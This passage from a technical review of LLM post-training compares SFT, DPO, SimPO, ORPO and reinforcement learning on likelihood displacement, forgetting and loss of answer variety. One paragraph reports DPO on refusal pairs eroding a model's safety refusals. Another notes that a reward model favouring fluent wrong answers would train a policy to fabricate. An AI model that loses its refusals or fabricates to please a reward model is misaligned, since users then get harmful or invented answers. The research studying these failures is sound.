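H₁ and H₂ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by the score based on these sums and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the preferred answers rose in groups with low scores but fell in groups with higher scores, with larger drops as the score increased. The similarity in wording between the two answers did not predict the effect.

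Likelihood displacement, in which preference training makes the preferred answer less likely, can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were already refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training requests and by a similar amount on new ones. The model had written both answers itself, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement.

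Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so much of the displacement in ordinary conversation is probably harmless. Displacement is most dangerous when the two responses in a pair are close variants of the same good behaviour and the opposite behaviour is harmful.

### Unlikely answers and the squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another explanation, which concerns rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to write. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A language model turns scores into probabilities, and the update lowers the rejected token's score while raising every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. After one large step, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely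 token has gained about ten percentage points, of which about nine came from the second and third tokens and less than one from the rejected token.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. DPO also pushes up the preferred answer, which counteracts the effect, but not always enough. In their experiments with small Pythia and Qwen models on conversation data, the probabilities of preferred answers, rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all fell during DPO. Meanwhile, the total log probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred answers rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, SFT had raised the log probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90.

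*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for the smallest of the Pythia models, with 410 million parameters. DPO lowered the log probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, and raised that of the model's top choices by 5.9. In a 100-token answer, a fall of 11.9 would mean that each token's probability fell by about 11% on average. The shift of probability toward the most likely tokens is more worrying, because those tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

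Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models, so SFT isn't the root cause. But Ren and Sutherland found that preferred answers lost more probability in DPO after longer SFT. In their theory, longer SFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens, which makes the squeezing effect stronger.

### Fine-tuning on both answers

Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so lowering their probability takes less probability from other responses. Many rejected answers are also reasonable responses that lost a comparison, and fine-tuning on them raises the probability of other reasonable responses.

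They compared this method with ordinary SFT on the preferred answers, with the same DPO training after each. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the model fine-tuned on both answers.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect after training on rejected answers, and better afterwards. The judges disagreed about how much better, and the models were small by current standards. Still, the extra SFT examples alone can't easily explain the reversal, since they had made the model worse before DPO.

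The result also shows that raising the probability of a bad answer in the reference model does not always make that answer more likely after preference training, contrary to a simple reading of the KL optimum. The optimum describes the model that perfect training would produce. Real training stops before reaching it, so the final model also depends on the path training takes, which Ren and Sutherland's method changes.

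Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, arrived at nearly the same method for the sake of privacy. They assume that an attacker can see the prompts and both answers but shouldn't learn which one a person chose. A choice between two answers to a political question, for example, might reveal the person's views. Their version of DPO adds carefully designed randomness to hide the choices, but an ordinary SFT stage on the preferred answers would give them away before DPO began. They therefore use this loss:

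−½ × [log π(y₁) + log π(y₂)]

Swapping the two answers leaves the loss unchanged, so this SFT stage reveals nothing about which answer was preferred. Jiang and colleagues argue that SFT before DPO only needs to adapt the model to the subject and format of the data, and that DPO can then teach the preference. With a moderate level of privacy, a Pythia model learned to favour the preferred answer, relative to its reference, in 59.8% of test pairs, compared with 62.5% for ordinary SFT and DPO. The private version had both a different SFT stage and added randomness, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of either change alone. The result does show that DPO can learn much of the preference from a reference model trained without preference information.

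### Dropping the reference or merging the stages

The reference costs memory and computation, and it can weaken useful updates, so several methods do without it. SimPO replaces the comparison with the reference by the average log probability per token:

−log σ(β × [log π(y₁)/n₁ − log π(y₂)/n₂] − γ)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Dividing by length brings the measure closer to the one that matters when the model generates text, and keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

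Yuan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on AlpacaEval, using win rates corrected for length. SimPO scored 27.3% against DPO's 22.6% for a Mistral model, and 30.7% against 24.3% for Llama 3. A frozen reference is therefore not essential for good results in conversation. But both models had first gone through SFT on about 200,000 conversations, so SimPO still depended on imitation for its starting point. It also had little chance to move far from that starting point, because preference training lasted for one pass, with a learning rate between a twentieth and a fortieth of the one used for SFT.

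ORPO goes further and merges SFT with preference training. Its loss for each pair is

−log π(y₁)/n₁ − λ × log σ(log[odds(y₁)/odds(y₂)])

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. In the second, odds(y) is p/(1 − p), where p is the model's typical probability per token for that answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.51 to the loss when λ is 1. If both probabilities halved, the comparison would rise by only 0.05, to 0.56, but the SFT part would rise by 0.69. ORPO can do without a reference model and an earlier SFT stage only because every update also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer.

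*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tests a method that ranks several answers to the same question and adds an SFT term. Removing that term cut pass@1 on a set of arithmetic problems from 39.75% to 6.69%, and pass@8 from 77.5% to 28%. Ranking alone evidently gave the model too little guidance about what to write. Arithmetic has few correct answers, though, so the drop might be smaller in conversation.

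### Adding imitation to DPO

Developers can also keep DPO and its reference, and add the SFT loss on the preferred answer with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO − λ × log π(y₁)

The extra term penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability, which directly opposes likelihood displacement. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drove the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and adding this term prevented it. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals. Removing similar pairs raised the refusal rate further, but it meant keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

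Discarding difficult preference pairs wastes a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) describes a compromise that uses these pairs for SFT instead. A pair of similar answers may be a poor comparison but still contain a good demonstration. With Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, this approach did better than DPO with an added SFT term.

The SFT term seems to bring only a small benefit for general conversation. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama 3 model that had already been through SFT. At a weight of 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The best weight was 0.03, which would have made the term about 6% as large as the DPO loss at that point.

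| Method | Win rate, corrected for length | Plain win rate | Pairs where the model favours the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with SFT term, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| DPO with negative m_ref set to zero | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Even the 1.8-point gain may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the imitation term's weight by its score on the same benchmark. A model just fine-tuned on conversations would probably gain little from more imitation. The term matters more where displacement does serious harm, as with refusals, or where the model has had no SFT, as in ORPO.

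Some developers use imitation throughout preference training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) fine-tunes a small Qwen model with SFT, then trains it with DPO, using a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference and adding an SFT term to the loss.

Even plain DPO can amount to imitation. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises its loss when the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

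π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β)

Here π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the shares of preferred and rejected answers that are y. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref and leaves π_w, which is also the target distribution for SFT on the preferred answers. A smaller β moves DPO's target further from π_ref in the same direction. Suppose the reference model gives clear and muddled answers equally often, and 60% of the preferred answers are clear. The target is then 60% clear answers for both SFT and DPO with β at 1, but 98% for DPO with β at the common setting of 0.1.

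The preferred answers in a preference dataset matter more than the rejected ones. When Pan and colleagues improved the preferred answers and left the rejected ones alone, the trained models got consistently better. When they changed the quality of the rejected answers, the results barely changed. A developer who can rewrite only one answer in each pair should therefore usually rewrite the preferred one, which would also serve as a demonstration in SFT.

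## What demonstrations teach badly and comparisons teach better

SFT is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to copy what an expert does. It raises the probability of an expert's answer to each prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to behaviour cloning, an older method that might, for example, teach a car to steer from recordings of human drivers. In both cases the training data shows what the expert did, but not how good or bad any other action would have been.

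### What a demonstration leaves out

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, the demonstration answers "100 °C", and the model gives that answer a probability of 60%. The loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to "212 °F", which is also right, or to "90 °C", which is wrong. SFT treats every departure from the example as equally bad. A labeller comparing the two alternatives would rank "212 °F" higher.

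Jiang and colleagues make the same point by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. The model samples an answer y, and its reward is

r(y) = 1/π(y) if y is exactly the example answer, and 0 otherwise

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y. If the example has a probability of 1%, the model writes it once in 100 attempts and gets a reward of 100, so the average push towards the example is the same as in SFT. "212 °F" gets nothing. The formula also shows that the reward is largest for examples the model would hardly ever write. A method called DFT removes this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability.

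Demonstrations also give no direct signal against a bad answer. Suppose a user wants an email asking a shop for a refund, and the demonstration leaves a blank for the order number. At first, the model writes an email like this 50% of the time, a rude one 20% of the time, and one with an invented order number 30% of the time. SFT might raise the share of good emails to 80%, but the remaining 20% could all have invented order numbers. A comparison between two emails that differ only in whether the order number is blank or invented would train the model directly against inventing it.

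It might seem that developers could supply the missing signal by treating the model's own answers as bad ones. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in one simple version of this idea the extra signal cancels out. Pushing down answers in proportion to how often the model writes them changes the parameters in the direction

−Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y) = −Σ ∇π(y) = 0

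Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the update is on average the same as in plain SFT. Bad answers contribute only when a person or program has labeled them as bad.

A third weakness is that the model learns from text it would not have written. Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners and then a shopping list. In the demonstrations, the shopping list always follows a correct menu. If the model puts chicken on Wednesday's menu, it has to continue from a mistake that its training examples never contained. Jiang and colleagues warn that such errors can compound. Even if the chance of a mistake stayed at 2% per sentence, 64% of 50-sentence answers would contain at least one.

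Researchers in robotics often solve this by letting the learner make mistakes and practise recovering from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument carries over to language models, because a model can't normally take back a token it has written the way a car can steer back into its lane. The model can only correct the mistake in later text, which it could also learn from demonstrations that include corrections.

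SFT has no way to mark one demonstration as better than another. If 70% of the demonstrations for a question about inflation are muddled and 30% are clear, a model that fits them perfectly will give a muddled explanation 70% of the time. A labeller who consistently prefers the clear explanation gives the model information that the demonstrations don't contain.

### Filtering and the model's own answers

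Developers can avoid some of these problems while still using only SFT. They can remove the muddled explanations and the emails with invented order numbers. They can also sample several answers from the model and fine-tune it on the good ones, so that it learns from its own text. But filtering needs a reliable judge, and it discards whatever the model could have learned from the rejected answers.

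In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what filtered demonstrations achieve and what comparisons add. They trained Qwen models to answer reasoning problems by writing logical formulas, running them through a solver and revising them. A teacher model attempted each problem several times, and for SFT the researchers kept only attempts that reached the right answer with formulas that represented the problem properly. For DPO, they paired these with failed attempts and with attempts that reached the right answer through weak formulas. Right answers with poor working are useful as rejected examples, though they are hard to use as demonstrations.

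The table shows the share of problems that each model got right in all four of four attempts.

| Model size | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion parameters | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion parameters | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

Filtered SFT produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, which is a good reason not to dismiss imitation. The largest model had little left to learn from the demonstrations, and SFT made it slightly less reliable. DPO then made it more reliable than it had been before SFT. These problems have answers a program can check, so filtering is easier here than it would be for refund emails.

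Fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered answers doesn't seem to help. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on its own most likely answers to 50,000 prompts, and its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. When they used DPO to train the original model to prefer those same answers to a smaller Llama model's, the average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but it didn't require any preferred answers better than the model's own.

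### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even if imitating the better of the two would make the model worse. They call this delta learning, after the difference in quality, or "delta", between the two answers.

Suppose we could score answers for accuracy and clarity. The model's usual answers score 8 for accuracy and 7 for clarity, the preferred answer scores 5 and 4, and the rejected one scores 3 and 4. SFT on the preferred answer pulls the model down towards 5 and 4. The comparison contains only the difference between the two answers, +2 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, because the faults they share cancel out. If the model can generalise from that difference, it becomes more accurate without becoming less clear.

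DPO makes this possible because it can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. Making both less likely was a danger with refusals, but it may be desirable when the preferred answer is worse than what the model already writes.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters that normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

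| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Imitating answers with three headings lowered the number, as expected, but preferring three to two raised it to 81. The reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings whatever the data. They also show a danger of comparisons, which is that a pair tells the model which way to go but not where to stop. The model trained to prefer three headings to two made nearly every word a heading, and nobody would want that from an assistant. (SFT on nine headings overshot too, so imitation doesn't always stop at the example either.)

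Results with ordinary answers were less dramatic. Geng and colleagues took the public preference dataset UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 or better. SFT on the remaining preferred answers cut the larger Llama's AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 8.9 and its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the original scores to 26.3 and 64.5. These results are direct evidence about chat because AlpacaEval tests general requests to an assistant. They are strong evidence that imitating weak answers does harm, but the gains from DPO were too small to show as convincingly that comparing weak answers does much good.

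Tülu 3, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, had learned from preference data that used answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but took every preferred answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion. They used no judge to compare the answers because they assumed that the larger model's would usually be better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks.

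Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answers still have to be good enough, roughly not much worse than the model's own. Above that level, the size of the gap between preferred and rejected answers mattered most. This is in tension with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the rejected answers hardly matters. Geng and colleagues also prove that two misleading teachers can still point a student in the right direction, but only for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

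### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Four of the researchers behind the hypothesis, including Geng and Ivison, also worked on Olmo 3, whose developers used the hypothesis to train their reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of the smaller Olmo 3 Think that had already been through SFT. More SFT on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered every score. They then paired each of that model's answers with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and used DPO to train the same starting model to prefer the larger model's answer.

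| Test | SFT model | After more SFT on the preferred answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

DPO greatly improved results in mathematics and code, and Ettinger and colleagues report that pass@k on competition problems also rose. But instruction following fell even further than with SFT. None of the ten tests involved a conversation. For the released model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 43.9 to 50.6, so it seems to have helped with chat too, though that comparison doesn't include a version with extra SFT.

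The Olmo 3 result can be described as delta learning, but the hypothesis does not easily explain it. The hypothesis concerns preferred answers no better than the model's own, but the larger Qwen3 model averaged 83.2 on these ten tests, far above Olmo's 70.3. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were still weaker than the data Olmo had already learned from. This is plausible, because they had checked much of the earlier data for correctness, for example by running the code, and did not check the new preferred answers this way. The extra SFT may also have pulled the model towards a different mix of prompts and a different way of reasoning.

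Whatever the cause, the same answers did harm when used as demonstrations but helped when used as half of a comparison. A model may therefore still be able to learn from comparisons after its developer has run out of good demonstrations.

### Forgetting

SFT can damage abilities that the new examples don't involve. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They took a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, already trained for conversation, and taught it mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six tests unrelated to the new task, including general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

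Training that teaches a model less of a new task usually also does less damage to its old abilities, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. SFT could not match those scores on the new task without losing old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss of those abilities.

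One explanation is that many different policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning finds one close to the original model. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "The capital is Canberra" 10%. If we sample answers and keep only the correct ones, 75% will be "Canberra" and 25% "The capital is Canberra". A model trained to match these shares is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is 1.3 bits. If every demonstration instead reads "The capital is Canberra", a model that copies it perfectly is also always right, but its KL divergence is 3.3 bits, because it no longer says "Canberra", which was the original model's more common correct answer.

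Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the closest distribution that is always correct. Under further assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy the model can represent.

The researchers tested the explanation on a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of digits and clothes. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. The more its answers about digits shifted from the original ones, the more it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence, which measures this shift, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

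That alone would show only a correlation, but the researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the demonstrations are close to what the model would write.

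Wrong answers did not explain the difference either. On the chemistry questions, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored them caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. It amounts to repeatedly sampling from the model and doing SFT on the correct answers. SimPO, which used wrong answers from another model, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. These results count against the view in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) that learning from wrong answers reduces forgetting.

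This account explains DPO less well, because DPO also learns from fixed answers. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven existing assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on a mixture of general data and legal or medical data. Across a wide range of abilities and habits, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.4% after DPO. In a further test with matched training conditions, the fall after DPO was still only 2.7%. One likely reason is that DPO limits drift from a frozen reference model, whereas SimPO has no reference model. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, however, they did not compare models that had learned equally much, so the models trained with DPO may also have forgotten less because they learned less.

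Much of what Thede and colleagues count as forgetting is a change in how the models converse rather than a loss of knowledge. After SFT on the legal mixture, the Llama models' answers became 36% less wordy, and their scores for keeping track of a conversation over several turns fell by 17%. Lawyers might welcome the shorter answers, but not the poorer tracking. Running DPO after SFT undid some of the damage, reducing the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

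Replacing the legal data with general assistant data did not reliably reduce the damage. Two common precautions reduced forgetting but also reduced how much the model learned about law. One was averaging the new model's parameters with the old ones, and the other was restricting how much of the model SFT could change.

### Why Thomson has no separate SFT stage

Drawing on this work, the information company Thomson Reuters left out a separate SFT stage when training its assistants for law, tax and journalism. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistants instead went through value training, further next-token training, DPO and reinforcement learning. The developers found that SFT could rapidly damage general abilities, even with a broad mixture of examples, and that DPO was much safer.

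Thomson's developers started from Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, which other developers had already trained to follow instructions and to reason. Another round of SFT could destroy abilities that these models had gained in post-training. A base model doesn't yet have an assistant's habits to lose, so Thomson's experience is a reason to be careful when retraining a finished assistant, but it gives little evidence about whether making one from a base model still requires SFT.

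Thomson's training also kept some imitation. Its DPO loss includes an SFT term on the preferred answer, with a separate weight for each dataset in the first round of DPO. The weight is large where an answer must contain exact facts or follow a fixed format, and small or zero for matters such as style, where many answers would do. This follows from the weakness of SFT in the boiling water example, because copying is most useful when other answers really are wrong. The developers had also put some instruction-style examples into the earlier next-token training.

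The report cites *CapTrack* and shares three authors with it, so its case against SFT is not independent of that work. DPO also lowered some scores. The first round raised Thomson's scores for reasoning by 5.1% and for safety and values by 4.5%, but lowered coding by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. The fall in writing matters for an assistant, even if it is much smaller than the damage the developers feared from SFT.

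### Invented facts

Demonstrations may also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a user asks when a small museum opened, and the labeller, who has looked it up, answers "1987". If the museum was missing from the base model's training data, SFT can make "1987" more likely either by teaching the model the date or by teaching it to always give a date when asked for one. That habit carries over to questions about every other museum missing from its training data.

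The labeller could write "I don't know" instead, but that would be the wrong lesson for a model that can already give the correct date. The right demonstration depends on what the model has already learned, which a labeller usually can't see. Sampling several answers to the same question helps a developer find out. If the year varies, the developer can train the model to express uncertainty, and if the model keeps giving the right year, the developer can leave that answer unchanged.

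There is some evidence for the danger. Raghavendra and colleagues' news-trained models invented details, and Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT copied its confidence but not its knowledge. Neither result isolates the effect of unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations. Thede and colleagues tested whether models stick to a supplied document and avoid common misconceptions, and found only minor changes after either SFT or DPO. That is evidence against a general collapse in honesty, but the tests didn't cover obscure facts like the museum's opening date.

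Comparisons can directly discourage a model from making things up, by ranking an honest "I don't know" above an invented year. Thomson's developers built pairs for its second round of DPO to discourage the model from fabricating sources. But this works only if the judge can spot the fabrication. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes well above an admission of ignorance, and a policy trained on that score would learn to make up answers when it doesn't know.

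### Memorising and generalising

Shenfeld and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) among several studies in which reinforcement learning did better than SFT on problems unlike the training examples. The title is a useful warning about SFT but too strong as a rule. After SFT on single news facts, Raghavendra and colleagues' models answered two-step questions they had never seen. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on poems, and the models learned to answer general questions. Both results would be hard to explain if SFT only made models memorise.

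In the digit experiment, SFT on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning kept old abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training method. The experiment measured forgetting, and the result might not hold for success on new kinds of problems. But when a study compares SFT on one set of answers with reinforcement learning on another, we can't know whether the method or the data made the difference.

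### Why reinforcement learning should help at all

Reinforcement learning with a reward model often gives better results than DPO on the same comparisons. This is puzzling because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the extra steps can't add information. The reward model contains at most the information in the comparisons, and the answers sampled from the policy contain no new human judgements.

The two routes provably lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of preferences. Training must also find the best solution each time. The first condition isn't far-fetched, because developers often build reward models and policies from the same kind of network, and even from the same SFT model.

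The gain from adding comparisons to demonstrations is easier to explain than the gain from reinforcement learning over DPO. Somebody has to make the comparisons, and these can contain information that the demonstrations lack, such as which of two refund emails is better. Even the unjudged pairs in delta learning contain information about which model is larger.

Swamy and colleagues favour explaining that second gain by the fact that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A reader can tell that a summary has missed the main point without being able to write a good summary. A reward model may therefore learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, whereas direct training has to search among all possible policies.

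They compared this with other explanations in experiments on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models. To keep the comparison fair, they used DPO for both routes and started both from the same SFT model. They found evidence against the view that reinforcement learning does better simply because it stays closer to the reference model, because sampling makes the computation easier, or because a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They don't rule out that each contributes something.

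If comparisons help because checking an answer is easier than writing one, their advantage should depend on the request. Checking whether an email is polite and leaves the order number blank takes much less skill than writing it, so a reward model should help a lot. But checking the year an obscure museum opened takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A reward model without that knowledge can't train the policy to give the right year, however many answers the policy samples.

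## How much variety of answers each stage removes

SFT and preference training both raise the probability of some answers and lower the probability of others, so an assistant usually gives less varied answers than its base model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the well-known complaint that ChatGPT could tell only a handful of jokes. Researchers disagree about which stage removes the most variety, partly because they measure different things and call them all diversity.

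### Wording, meaning and correct solutions

Suppose a user asks what to do on a rainy Sunday, and we sample three answers:

- "Visit a museum."
- "You could spend the afternoon looking round an art gallery."
- "Visit a friend."

The museum and friend answers share two of their three words but are different suggestions, while the gallery answer is nearly the same suggestion as the museum answer and shares no words with it.

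Researchers measure variety of wording by counting words and phrases. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, so a high score means little variety. EAD counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all the answers and adjusts for length.

To measure variety of meaning, researchers often use Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The variety of a set of answers is

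D = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the museum and gallery answers have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the answer about visiting a friend, D is 0.57. If all three answers were as alike as the museum and gallery answers, D would be 0.1.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of answers. The score is 1.2 for the museum and gallery answers, and almost 2 for the museum and friend answers.

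Neither kind of measure accounts for whether an answer is correct. A model asked for 25% of 80 might divide 80 by 4 or multiply it by 0.25, and both solutions are correct. A wrong answer, such as 25, would also add variety, but not useful variety. When answers can be checked, researchers can discard the wrong ones and measure the variety of the rest.

SFT is meant to remove much of this variety. A base model asked for the capital of France might respond with "Paris", a quiz or an advertisement for shoes, and SFT trains it to answer "Paris" every time. The loss of variety is a problem when a request has many good answers. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and an assistant that always takes the same side of a contested question gives that side to all its users.

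Repeated sampling also depends on variety, because a second attempt helps only if it differs from the first. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderate amount of SFT with an excessive amount on mathematics problems. The extra training raised pass@1 from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the further gain from repeated sampling fell from 15.3 points to 11.2.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The makers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, to find where variety disappears. One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, which reasons before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The other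 six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested topics. They usually took 500 prompts per task and sampled 16 answers to each. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring variety, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows changes in variety of meaning as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

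| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

Sets of 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 different answers on average, measured by the Vendi score, compared with about 1.8 for either finished assistant.

Variety of wording mostly held steady or rose. For stories, the Think line's score for variety of wording (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that assistants say much the same thing in varied words. Some of the rise may simply come from the trained model repeating itself less within each story than the base model did, because EAD pools all 16 answers and so also drops when a phrase recurs within one story.

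### Wrong answers removed and right answers made alike

A program could check the answers to six of the tasks. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers and again among only the correct ones. Variety lost among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest of the loss comes from removing mistakes.

How much of the loss in variety was among correct answers depended heavily on the task. For instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, the share was 83%. It was 57 to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Most of the base model's HumanEval programs failed their tests, and these failures accounted for most of its variety, which was 0.41 across all its programs but only 0.12 across the correct ones. The finished Instruct model's variety was 0.09 on either count.

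The figures are not fully comparable, because variety among correct answers can be measured only when a model answers a prompt correctly at least twice. The base model's figure therefore covers only problems it solved more than once, which are probably the easier ones.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, repeated sampling can improve its accuracy less. On school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, from 93%. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49%. Taking the most common answer added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about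 twice as varied.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The creative writing test used WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the finished Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Both models' stories also had 63% less variety in meaning than the base model's. The effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

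SFT caused most of the gain in win rate and most of the loss of variety. After SFT alone, the Instruct model won 93% of comparisons and had lost 49% of the variety. The later stages raised its win rate by four points and reduced variety by about another 13 points.

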